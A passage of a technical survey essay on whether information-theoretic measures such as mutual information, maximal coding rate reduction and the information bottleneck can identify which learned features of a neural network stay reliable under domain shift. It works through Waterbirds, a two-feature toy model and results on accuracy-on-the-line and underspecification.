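# Can information-theoretic measures tell which of a network's learned content stays reliable under domain shift?

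## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts those labels, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere, so a network can do well on data like its training data and badly on data from another hospital, camera or year. Information theory measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another, and it offers several ways to describe what a network has learned. Researchers would like to use these measures to predict which part of that learning will stay reliable when the data changes.

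A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The network has to label each image "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training images, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest, so both bird and background predict the label. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so only the bird still predicts the label.

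*Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that the training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A program that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. On the 5,794 test images, it would label exactly half correctly and get every image with a mismatched bird and background wrong. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version, Waterbirds-100%, whose training set has no mismatched images, so bird and background fit the training labels equally well.

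The training domain is the distribution of inputs and labels on which the network trained ("in-distribution" in the papers). A new domain is a different distribution on which the network is used ("out-of-distribution", or OOD), and domain shift is the change between them. Learned content is whatever in the network's weights or activations carries predictive regularities from the training data. It is reliable if predictions that rest on it stay correct in the new domain. Reliability is therefore relative to a stated shift. For example, content about the background remains useful if new bird images have the same 95:5 mix, but is useless if they come from a zoo. A stable feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of the bird, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain under consideration. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training domain but has a different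 relation to it elsewhere.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem to three binary variables in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*. The label Y takes each value with equal probability. The stable feature C always equals Y. The unstable feature S differs from Y with probability δ, which varies by domain. For example, δ could be 5% in the training domain, as in Waterbirds, and 95% in a new domain where the association between background and bird has reversed. The paper's own coding-rate encoder scored below chance on the mismatched Waterbirds images.

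Researchers distinguish covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the input does not, from concept shift, in which that probability changes. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) writes the total shift as a sum of one information term for each. In the small example, the reversal is pure covariate shift if both features are given, because C determines the label in every domain and the only change is that mismatched pairs go from rare to common. But if a network's representation (the internal activations z that it computes from an input x) retains only S, the probability that the label is 1 when z is 1 drops from 95% to 5%. This is latent concept shift, a change in the probability of the label given the representation. It arises because the network discarded C, which is why it makes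 sense to look inside the network for signs of trouble.

### The measures

Five quantities recur in nearly every paper on the subject.

- Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.29.
- Mutual information, I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S), is the average number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. In the training domain the background cuts uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.29, so I(S;Y) = 0.71.
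- Conditional mutual information, I(S;Y|C), is what S adds for somebody who already has C. Since C settles the label, I(S;Y|C) = 0. In the other direction, I(C;Y|S) = 0.29.
- Cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y), is the average penalty in bits for predicting with probabilities q when outcomes follow p. Classifiers usually train by minimising it. A forecaster who announces "95% heads" for a fair coin pays 2.20 bits a toss.
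- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q), is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p, so it isolates the part of the penalty that comes from wrong probabilities. For that forecaster it is 2.20 − 1 = 1.20 bits.

Federici and colleagues define error, in both the training domain and the new one, as the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the network's. A network that reads only S and always assigns 95% probability to the label S points to has zero error in the training domain, because 95% is the correct probability there. After the reversal, its cross-entropy rises from 0.29 to 4.11 bits and its KL divergence from 0 to 3.82 bits. The mutual information between S and Y, however, is 0.71 bits in both domains. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are associated, not which value goes with which, so a background that is wrong 95% of the time provides as much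 information about the label as one that is right 95% of the time.

### Three versions of the question

The question "Can we tell reliable content from unreliable content?" combines at least three tasks, and much confusion in this area comes from citing evidence for one task to support another.

One task is to predict which of two networks, equally accurate in the training domain, will fail in the new one. In an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, nobody could have picked the safer network from average accuracy. They trained one network to minimise average loss, as is usual, and another with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever of the four bird-and-background groups is doing worst. When they stopped training early, the two networks scored 93.8% and 93.2% on images mixed as in training, but 6.7% and 86.0% on their worst groups. When they trained to convergence, the averages were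 97.3% and 97.4%, and the worst-group scores were 60.0% and 76.9%.

Another task is to audit the features inside a single network to find which are unreliable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is hard. Suppose a translation model is trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and one of its neurons is active whenever it produces the Spanish masculine article. The neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both descriptions fit the training data equally well, so only an input with a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor can distinguish them. The paper concludes that a claim about a network's internals should count as evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This standard also applies to claims stated in bits.

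The remaining task is to flag which of a single network's predictions in the new domain are wrong. For this, the measure must score each image rather than each network or feature.

Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. A number that ranks networks correctly has only one value per network, so it cannot flag individual answers. A score that ranks one network's answers well may be on a different scale in another network, which would make it useless for comparing the two. An auditor who correctly reports that a network relies on the background still needs a way to tell which new backgrounds will mislead it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives some empirical reason to expect such differences. It examined 56 models on OOD detection, the task of recognising that an input comes from outside the training domain. Averaged over detection methods, detection improved with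 training-domain accuracy up to a point and then got worse. Ranking networks by one desirable property can therefore give a different order from ranking them by another. This result applies to flagging only by analogy, because an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong answer.

### What a fair test requires

A comparison of networks should match them on training-domain accuracy or control for it statistically. Otherwise a measure can seem to predict reliability under domain shift merely because better-trained networks tend to do better in every domain.

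The measure must also be fully specified before anyone looks at the new domain. Mutual information in a deep network depends on the choice of layer and estimator, and with enough choices some combination will fit any set of results after the fact. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue similarly in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a training method designed for domain shift is incomplete without a stated rule for selecting the final model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the new domain must stay unseen and that researchers should limit the leakage of test information. It also notes that the usual definition of the task doesn't mention pretrained weights. A network pretrained on a large image collection may already have been trained on images from the "new" domain.

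Labels from the new domain should be used only for scoring. This rule is easy to break without noticing. In Waterbirds, for example, the validation images that researchers use for tuning have the same even split of backgrounds as the test images (467, 466, 133 and 133 per group), so anyone who chooses a layer or a stopping point by validation accuracy has already used labelled data from the new domain. Using unlabelled inputs from the new domain is legitimate. A method for flagging answers has to see the input it is scoring, and many methods for estimating accuracy use a batch of unlabelled new images. But working with these inputs is a different and easier problem than forecasting from the training domain alone.

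Testing a measure on one shift is not enough either, because success on one new domain seems to be weak evidence of success on the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on a dataset called SNLI, scored 86.0% on one of the seven and 49.7%, which is chance, on another. To check whether good performance on one new dataset goes with good performance on another, they tracked each model through fine-tuning, predicted its accuracy on each new dataset from its training-domain accuracy, and correlated the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted accuracy. Some pairs of datasets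 correlated positively and others negatively, and the sign for the same pair could differ between models. The experiments cover only one task and models fine-tuned on at most 128 examples, so the lack of a consistent pattern may not hold more generally.

Finally, a measure should be compared with simple baselines. An elaborate quantity adds nothing if it predicts failure no better than one already available. One such baseline is the network's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigns to any label. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) reports that confidence-based predictors can fail under large changes of visual style, where models remain confidently wrong, and that measures of model complexity transfer weakly to new domains. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues more broadly that estimates drawn only from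 the model under evaluation become less reliable as the shift biases the model's predictions. Both papers propose a replacement, so a weak baseline helps their case, but the small example supports them. The network that reads only S has a confidence of 95% on every input in every domain, including the one where it is wrong 95% of the time. Baselines also need proper tuning. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched the state of the art among specialised methods across seven datasets.

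### Scoring a score: AUROC

Papers on flagging answers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Suppose a network gives three correct answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to rank above correct ones. Ties count half, so the network that reads only S, whose confidence is always 95%, gets exactly 0.5.

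AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be very overconfident and still have a high AUROC. A less obvious problem is that mixing domains can inflate AUROC. Suppose a test pools 100 answers from the training domain, 95 of them correct, with 100 from a new domain, 50 of them correct. If the score is 1 for every answer from the training domain and 0 for every answer from the new one, its AUROC is 0.78 on the pool. Within either domain it is only 0.5, because correct and wrong answers all get the same score.

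### Accuracy on the line

Of the baselines that take little compute, training-domain accuracy has proved the hardest to beat. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy in the training domain against its accuracy in a new one. Because raw accuracies bunch up near 100%, they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which turns a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, 98% about 2). On many shifts the models then fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10 and tested on a re-collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years and scored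 on the region of the world where they did worst, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of data moved models along the line but rarely off it. Accuracy still dropped in the new domain, but the size of the drop could be predicted from accuracy in the training domain.

When one number that everybody already computes accounts for 99% of the differences, any other measure, including an information-theoretic one, can explain at most 1% more.

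Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. On Camelyon17, a task of spotting tumour tissue in slides from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy in the training domain scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) then showed that the relation can be inverse. Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks for the same tumour task and retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher accuracy in the training domain had lower accuracy at the new hospital. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. Earlier studies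 had missed this pattern. They had compared many architectures at one stopping point, which can hide a trade-off within each network. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared and the results formed a vertical band.

Both findings can be true, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network that judges by the bird is right 90% of the time in every domain, because some birds are hard to make out, while one that judges by the background is right 95% of the time in training. If the background still works 92% of the time in a mildly different domain, switching from bird to background gains five points in training and two in the new domain. Accuracy rises in both, which is the pattern called accuracy on the line. If the association reverses, the same switch cuts accuracy in the new domain from 90% to 5%. The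 spurious feature is equally present in both cases, but relying on it lowers accuracy only when the shift is severe enough.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this to criticize the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. Under those conditions a strong positive line should not appear, but most of the leading datasets show one. In the conference version, they conclude that those datasets are probably the wrong place to study spurious features, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old associations. If they are right, the accuracy baseline is strong partly because of which test sets researchers have happened to use.

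Average accuracy on a new domain can also hide failures on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the new-domain examples for subsets on which better training-domain accuracy goes with worse new-domain accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the whole. This result calls for a little caution because the search was designed to find such subsets. But they measured the correlation on models that had not been used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. Some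 datasets have no large subset of this kind; on PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, it was 6% of the images. The final NeurIPS abstract softens the claim that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of aggregation, saying instead that it "can be" one. The negative correlations did not appear when the subsets were made up of the images farthest from the training data in the embedding space of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, so distance from the training data was a poor guide to where the spurious features reduced accuracy.

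Vision-language models that classify without task-specific training still showed positive correlations, between 0.62 and 1.00, on these hidden subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not interpret this as robustness, because such models may have seen all of the data or none of it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which studies shifts in how labels are distributed across data sources, finds that even worst-group accuracy in the training domain did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy in the new domain over five random seeds. The size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy in the new domain well, but it is usually unknown beforehand.

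Training-domain accuracy is therefore a nearly unbeatable predictor of new-domain accuracy on mild shifts scored by averages, but it is nearly worthless, or even misleading, where a spurious association breaks. A measure tested only on mild shifts has almost no room to improve on this baseline, and one tested only on reversals is compared with a baseline that has already failed. The residuals used by Boglioni and colleagues suggest a way to make the two cases comparable. One can predict each network's new-domain accuracy from its training-domain accuracy, then test whether the measure correlates with the residuals, on several shifts and for both worst-group and average accuracy.

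## Can data from the training domain alone tell reliable from unreliable content?

A feature's relation to the label in one domain does not determine its relation to the label in another. The two-feature model of Zhou and colleagues makes this point precise. In that model, feature C always equals the label Y, while feature S disagrees with Y at a rate δ that varies by domain.

Suppose S never disagrees with Y in training. Then C, S and Y are all 0 in half of the training examples and all 1 in the other half. Swapping the columns for C and S leaves the dataset unchanged, so any score computed from a feature's joint distribution with the label is the same for both. Each has 1 bit of mutual information with the label and adds 0 bits given the other. Collecting more training data would not help. Waterbirds-100%, which has no mismatched training images, comes close to this case. A person knows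 to trust the bird because the label is about birds, but that knowledge is not in the joint distribution.

### When a few examples disagree

Now let S disagree with Y 5% of the time in training and 95% of the time in the new domain. As in the earlier calculation, I(S;Y) is 0.71 bits in both domains. But a classifier that learned to predict Y from S in training has an average log loss of 4.11 bits per label in the new domain, compared with 1 bit for random guessing.

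S still carries the same information about the label. A new classifier fitted to labels from the new domain would learn that the relationship between S and the label is reversed, and would err only 5% of the time.

Comparing the two features within the training domain identifies the reliable one here, but only because the model makes C a perfect predictor of Y. The mismatches reduce I(S;Y) to 0.71 bits, while I(C;Y) is 1 bit, so a rule of trusting the more informative feature correctly picks C. In the earlier example, where the bird is right 90% of the time and the background is right 95% of the time in training, the same rule would pick the background.

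A cleverer rule would not do better, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* with images of handwritten digits in two colours. When they pool data from two domains of equal size, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85%. Shape could be the stable feature, agreeing with the label 75% of the time in both domains, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or colour could be stable at 85% in both, with shape at 80% in one and 70% in the other. The pooled distribution is exactly the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the pooled data can tell which feature is stable. Mutual information with the label, for example, is 0.19 bits for shape and 0.39 for colour in either case.

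Lin and colleagues then built both datasets and trained several methods on each. The table gives accuracy in a test domain where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Domain labels in training? | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
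| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, and environment inference uses a biased network to infer which domain each example came from. Either method can appear to work when tested on only one of the two datasets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. It is the only method in the table that does well in both columns, and the only one given the domain labels.

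Lin and colleagues also prove a general version, in which stable features are defined as the direct causes of the label. For any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several domains, there is another process that generates the same distribution but in which some of the originally spurious features are stable. This is a stronger obstacle than a shortage of data or a poor estimator of mutual information, because it remains even when the pooled distribution is known perfectly.

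In practice, label noise can make a spurious feature the better predictor. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) varied the amount of label noise in a dataset of coloured digits. Models with higher training-domain accuracy tended to have higher accuracy in the new domain when few training labels were wrong, but lower accuracy when many were. On a set of satellite images, this negative correlation disappeared if training stopped before the network had fitted the noisy labels. Whether the more accurate network is also more reliable in a new domain can therefore depend on how many training labels are wrong.

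### Maximal coding rate reduction

Mutual information fails in the two-feature model, possibly because it is too crude, and a measure that captures more about how a representation is arranged might do better. Maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²) is such a measure. Its proponents use it as a training objective and to derive whole network architectures. Zhou and colleagues chose it as their main target.

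Let Z be a table whose n columns are the network's representations of n inputs, each a list of d numbers scaled to length 1. Let Z_y contain the n_y columns that belong to class y, and let ε be the precision at which one wants to store them. The objective is

J = ½ log det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ) − Σ_y (n_y/2n) log det(I + (d/n_yε²) Z_yZ_yᵀ).

The determinant grows as the columns spread out over more directions. The term before the minus sign, called expansion, is roughly the number of bits per input needed to store all the representations together. The term after it, called compression, is the average number needed to store each class separately. A network that maximises the difference spreads out the whole set while keeping each class compact. Ideally, the classes end up at right angles to one another.

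Take one encoder that reads only C and another that reads only S. Each maps the value 0 to the point (1,0) and the value 1 to the point (0,1). With a = 2/ε², the encoder that reads C attains the highest possible value, log(1 + a/2) − ½ log(1 + a), in every domain. The encoder that reads S falls short of it by

½ log(1 + a²δ(1−δ)/(1+a)).

For a = 2, the maximum is 0.208 bits. The S encoder reaches 0.163 bits when the mismatch rate is 5% and 0.198 bits when it is 1%. The coding value depends on the mismatch rate δ only through δ(1−δ), which is the same for 5% and 95%, so the reversal changes neither the coding value nor the mutual information.

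Zhou and colleagues derive their main theorem from this. For any tolerance, however small, there are training domains where the S encoder comes within that tolerance of the best possible coding value, and a new domain where the best classifier trained on top of it is wrong almost every time. Every input in the new domain was also possible in training, and the C encoder would have made no errors there. In a simulation with training mismatch rates of at most 0.1%, the S encoder's error in the new domain was 99.9%. Increasing the sample from a thousand to a million examples per domain improved the estimates of the coding value but did not change the error.

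If mismatches never occur in training, the S encoder is exactly optimal and has 100% error after a full reversal. But then none of the inputs in the new domain appeared in training, so this case is weaker evidence than it appears.

Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge a limit on their main theorem. At any positive noise, the C encoder scores strictly higher than the S encoder. If all four combinations of C and S occur in training, every encoder that attains the exact maximum also supports a classifier with no errors in any new domain of the model. The exact maximum requires each class to stay on its own line, so a landbird on water must stay with the other landbirds. The failure therefore occurs in encoders that are only nearly optimal. The theorem is still relevant to trained networks, which are at best nearly optimal, but Zhou and colleagues wrote their two encoders by hand and leave open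 whether ordinary training would produce the bad one.

The theorem fixes the precision ε before it chooses the noise. At a given noise level, a finer precision widens the gap between the encoders without limit, so a user of MCR² who had some idea of the noise could choose ε to widen the gap. The theorem also uses a large shift, from a mismatch rate of δ to 1−δ. This makes mismatched inputs (1−δ)/δ times as common, which is 19 times for δ = 5% and 999 times for δ = 0.1%. The theorem does not rule out a guarantee for shifts that keep this ratio small.

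### Requiring the same optimum in every training domain

Because IRM succeeded with domain labels, an obvious fix is to make the coding objective require some agreement between training domains too. Zhou and colleagues formulate this as invariant coding rate reduction, which applies a linear operator to the representation and requires the same operator to give the highest attainable coding value in every training domain.

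The S encoder passes. After the operator is applied, its coding value depends on δ(1−δ), where δ is the mismatch rate, and on the angle between the two output directions. A right angle is best at every mismatch rate except 50%, where all angles tie. The unchanged representation already has a right angle, so leaving it alone is optimal in every training domain and in the reversed domain. In simulations with training mismatch rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, a right angle was best in every run, and the error in a domain with 99% mismatches was about 99%.

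The requirement fails because the coding objective measures only how well separated the classes are, and they are equally easy to separate whether S usually agrees with the label or usually contradicts it. The probability that the label is 1 when S is 1 is 99.5%, 99% and 98% in those three training domains. With enough data to distinguish these values, a test of whether that probability stays constant would reject S.

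### The result on Waterbirds

To test whether any of this happens in a real network, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, from scratch with MCR² on Waterbirds. They then fitted a linear classifier to its representations of the training images. The classifier was right on 46.84% of the 2,897 test images with mismatched backgrounds, slightly worse than random guessing. It correctly classified 57.07% of the landbirds on water but only 10.90% of the waterbirds on land.

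The last figure can't all be attributed to the background. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a classifier that chose "landbird" whenever it was unsure would also do badly on them. The paper describes one random seed and doesn't compare the result with the same network trained in the ordinary way. MCR² is also not unusual in failing like this. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that ordinary training also fell below chance when an extreme artificial correlation in medical data flipped. Methods designed for domain shift did better there, but still much worse than a model could do without the spurious feature. The Waterbirds result therefore supports the claim that a coding objective gives no protection, but not the claim that it makes matters worse.

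### Equally accurate networks that diverge

The same ambiguity arises between whole networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same accuracy on fresh data from the training domain. They contrast this with structural failure, where the most accurate predictor in the training domain has to use a spurious feature, such as colour in the digits whose shape is stable. Under structural failure, one would expect two identically trained networks to fail in the same way. Under underspecification, a reliable network may exist that is just as accurate in the training domain, but nothing in the procedure favours it over the others.

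A simple example is the standard epidemic model, in which the early growth in infections depends on the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of how long people stay infectious. Early data determine that difference but neither quantity by itself. Two fitted models can therefore match every observed case and still predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They found a similar result when they fine-tuned 100 versions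 of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for various professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The size of the effect varies a lot. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation across the ResNet-50 copies was only 0.2 points. The effect is consistent with Miller and colleagues' finding that training-domain accuracy often predicts new-domain accuracy almost perfectly. They compared models of very different accuracy, whereas the copies here differ by a tenth of a point in the training domain, too little to explain much of their variation in new domains.

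In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues also analyse very wide networks with random first layers theoretically. Two such networks have practically the same training-domain error, but there is a small shift that triples the error of one and barely affects the other. By symmetry, another shift does the reverse. A measure that assigns one number to each network without taking account of the shift therefore cannot rank the pair correctly for both shifts.

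*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer, and tested whether random seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. The correlation was never below 96.6% for handwritten digits, but it fell as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars. Choosing the network that does best on one test set is therefore not a dependable substitute for knowing why it did well.

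The timing of a measurement can also matter. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found that the initial weights had a substantial effect on new-domain accuracy. The paper also found that variation in the code each network developed was related to new-domain accuracy early in training, but the finished networks showed no clear relationship. There were only 20 data points at each stage, so the difference between the stages is suggestive at best.

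### Biases, weights and further domains

The most natural defence of training-domain measures is that real networks learn some features much more easily than others, whereas the model treats C and S as interchangeable columns of zeros and ones. If the easily learned features also tended to be the stable ones, a measure of how easily a network learns a feature would help predict whether that feature is stable.

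A bias helps only where it suits the shift. With the same bias, environment inference scored 67.2% on one version of the digits and 17.8% on the other. A bias chosen for a known shift is more dependable. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained five pairs of networks for a control task, each with one ordinary network and one with a symmetry built into its design. The built-in symmetry gave an advantage on unseen cases that persisted across the five training runs, so the advantage came from the architecture and not from a lucky seed. But the designers had to know, from something other than the training data, which symmetry the new cases would have.

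Another reply is that a network's weights contain more than the statistics of its inputs and outputs. If S always matches C in training, a network that uses C and a network that uses S give the same answer to every training input, but they are different functions. An engineer can tell them apart without labels from the new domain by feeding in an artificial input with C = 1 and S = 0. A measure of the weights, such as the complexity of the learned solution, might also distinguish them.

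That would be real progress on finding out which feature a network relies on, but it wouldn't establish that the feature is stable. There could be a second world with the same training data, in which S always equals the label and C can reverse. The network that relies on C has the same weights in both worlds, so every measure of its weights, activations and training data has the same value in both. Yet the network is perfectly reliable in one world and can be wrong every time in the other. The original argument therefore does extend to weights, but it only rules out certainty. A measure could still be right most of the time if one of the two worlds is much more common in practice.

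Data from several domains change the problem more fundamentally, because they make it possible to detect features whose relation to the label varies between training domains. In the digit example, domain labels allowed IRM to succeed in both cases. Lin and colleagues show that weaker information, such as when or where each example was collected, can sometimes replace these labels. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses a quantity called the domain shattering dimension to determine how many domains are needed, and *Rural Readiness* (2026) gives lower bounds, and nearly matching upper bounds, for domains that an adversary chooses.

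### Guarantees under stated assumptions

Guarantees are still possible, but they need an assumption that rules out the unfavourable worlds. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* shows why by pairing any domain with a companion in which a proportion λ of the examples come from the original domain with their labels reversed, and the rest are easy examples. Every classifier has an error of at least λ/(1+λ) on one of the two domains, which is a third when λ = ½. Any guarantee of a lower error must therefore specify which domains it covers.

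In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the true labelling rule belongs to a stated set of candidates and that the training labels follow it. Their learner keeps every candidate that fits all the training data. If the remaining candidates agree on the label for a new input, the learner gives that label with a guarantee that it is correct; otherwise it offers no guarantee. The guarantee holds however the inputs shift, because the true rule is always among the remaining candidates. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner could safely guarantee its answers on more inputs.

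In the small example, suppose the candidates are "the label equals C" and "the label equals S". If training contains no mismatches, both fit the data. They agree on matched inputs and disagree on mismatched ones, so in a new domain with 95% mismatches the learner can guarantee the correctness of only 5% of its answers. A single mismatched training example rules out the second candidate, and the learner can then guarantee all its answers.

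This is hard to use with large networks, because they can represent so many functions that, for most new inputs, some candidate that fits the training data would give a different answer. In the experiments on underspecification, pairs of ResNet-50s that differed only in their seed disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images. Agreement among a few trained networks wouldn't be a safe guarantee either, because they might all have learned the background. Balcan and colleagues obtain large guaranteed regions for simpler cases, such as straight decision boundaries with well-behaved input distributions, and extend the approach to data that no candidate fits perfectly.

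Zhou and colleagues bound how much any fixed classifier's error rate can change between domains. If the share of each class stays the same, the error rate changes by at most the average distance between each class's old and new distributions of representations. (The distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.) For the S encoder, a reversal from 5% to 95% moves each class's distribution by 0.90, and the error rises by exactly 90 points, the most the bound allows. But evaluating the bound requires labels from the new domain, or independent grounds for believing that each class's distribution stays the same.

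### How much room is left for a measure

Unlabelled inputs from the new domain fall between the two extremes. In the small example, they would show that C and S now disagree 95% of the time, which is a clear warning but does not show which feature to trust. If the network has kept only S, even that warning disappears, because its representation takes each of its two values half of the time both before and after the reversal. Nothing computed from the distribution of representations alone would change.

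The argument rules out a measure of training-domain content that is correct for every possible shift, but not one that predicts failure well for common shifts, because those may have regularities that the two-feature model leaves out. *ODP-Bench* (2025) suggests that success depends on the kind of shift. It tested ten methods of predicting model performance on 29 shifted datasets and counted a method as effective if its rank correlation with actual performance exceeded 0.7. Many methods were effective on artificial corruptions such as added noise, which earlier papers had mostly used, but fewer than half were effective when the shift came from differences in how people collected the data.

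## Does compression, or comparison across domains, isolate the reliable part?

An alternative to scoring features after training is to change the training objective so that the network drops the unreliable ones. Researchers have tried limiting how much the representation stores about the input, in the hope that the network will discard spurious details first. They have also tried training on several domains and penalising anything whose relation to the label varies between them.

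### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000 as a way to compress data without losing what matters for a task. For a network with representation z, the aim is to maximise

I(z;y) − λ I(x;z),

where λ sets a price on each bit that z stores about the input. An accidental detail of the training images takes up storage and may add little to the prediction of the label, so a network that has to pay for storage should drop it.

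The table applies this to the two-feature model with a 5% mismatch rate. It covers the original case, where the bird always indicates the right label, and a case where the bird is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the background's.

| What z keeps | Bits stored, bird always right | Bits about the label | Bits stored, bird right 90% | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
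| Bird | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Background | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

When the bird always predicts the label correctly, the background takes 0.29 bits to store and adds nothing to the prediction. Keeping only the bird is then best at any penalty per stored bit between 0 and 1. This is an advantage over ordinary training, which does not penalize redundant features. When the bird is correct only 90% of the time, the same objective does harm, because at penalties between about 0.20 and 0.71, keeping the background and dropping the bird scores best of these options.

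Compression can also favour a spurious feature because that feature is simpler. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the label depends, with some noise, on whether two stable features differ, while a single spurious feature copies the label with less noise. Keeping both stable features takes 2 bits, and keeping the spurious one takes 1. (An encoder could store whether the stable features differ in 1 bit, but the spurious feature would still predict the label better.) In *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2024) need compression anyway, because their devices have to transmit z over a radio link. They also conclude that a bottleneck isn't enough, since spurious features can be less complex than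 causal ones.

### Do trained networks compress?

Ordinary training has no term for I(x;z). Some researchers claimed that networks compress anyway, because stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights on small random batches, gradually lowers I(x;z). They also claimed that this compression is why networks generalise. Others disputed this, as Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*. One difficulty is that I(x;z) is infinite in a deterministic network with continuous activations.

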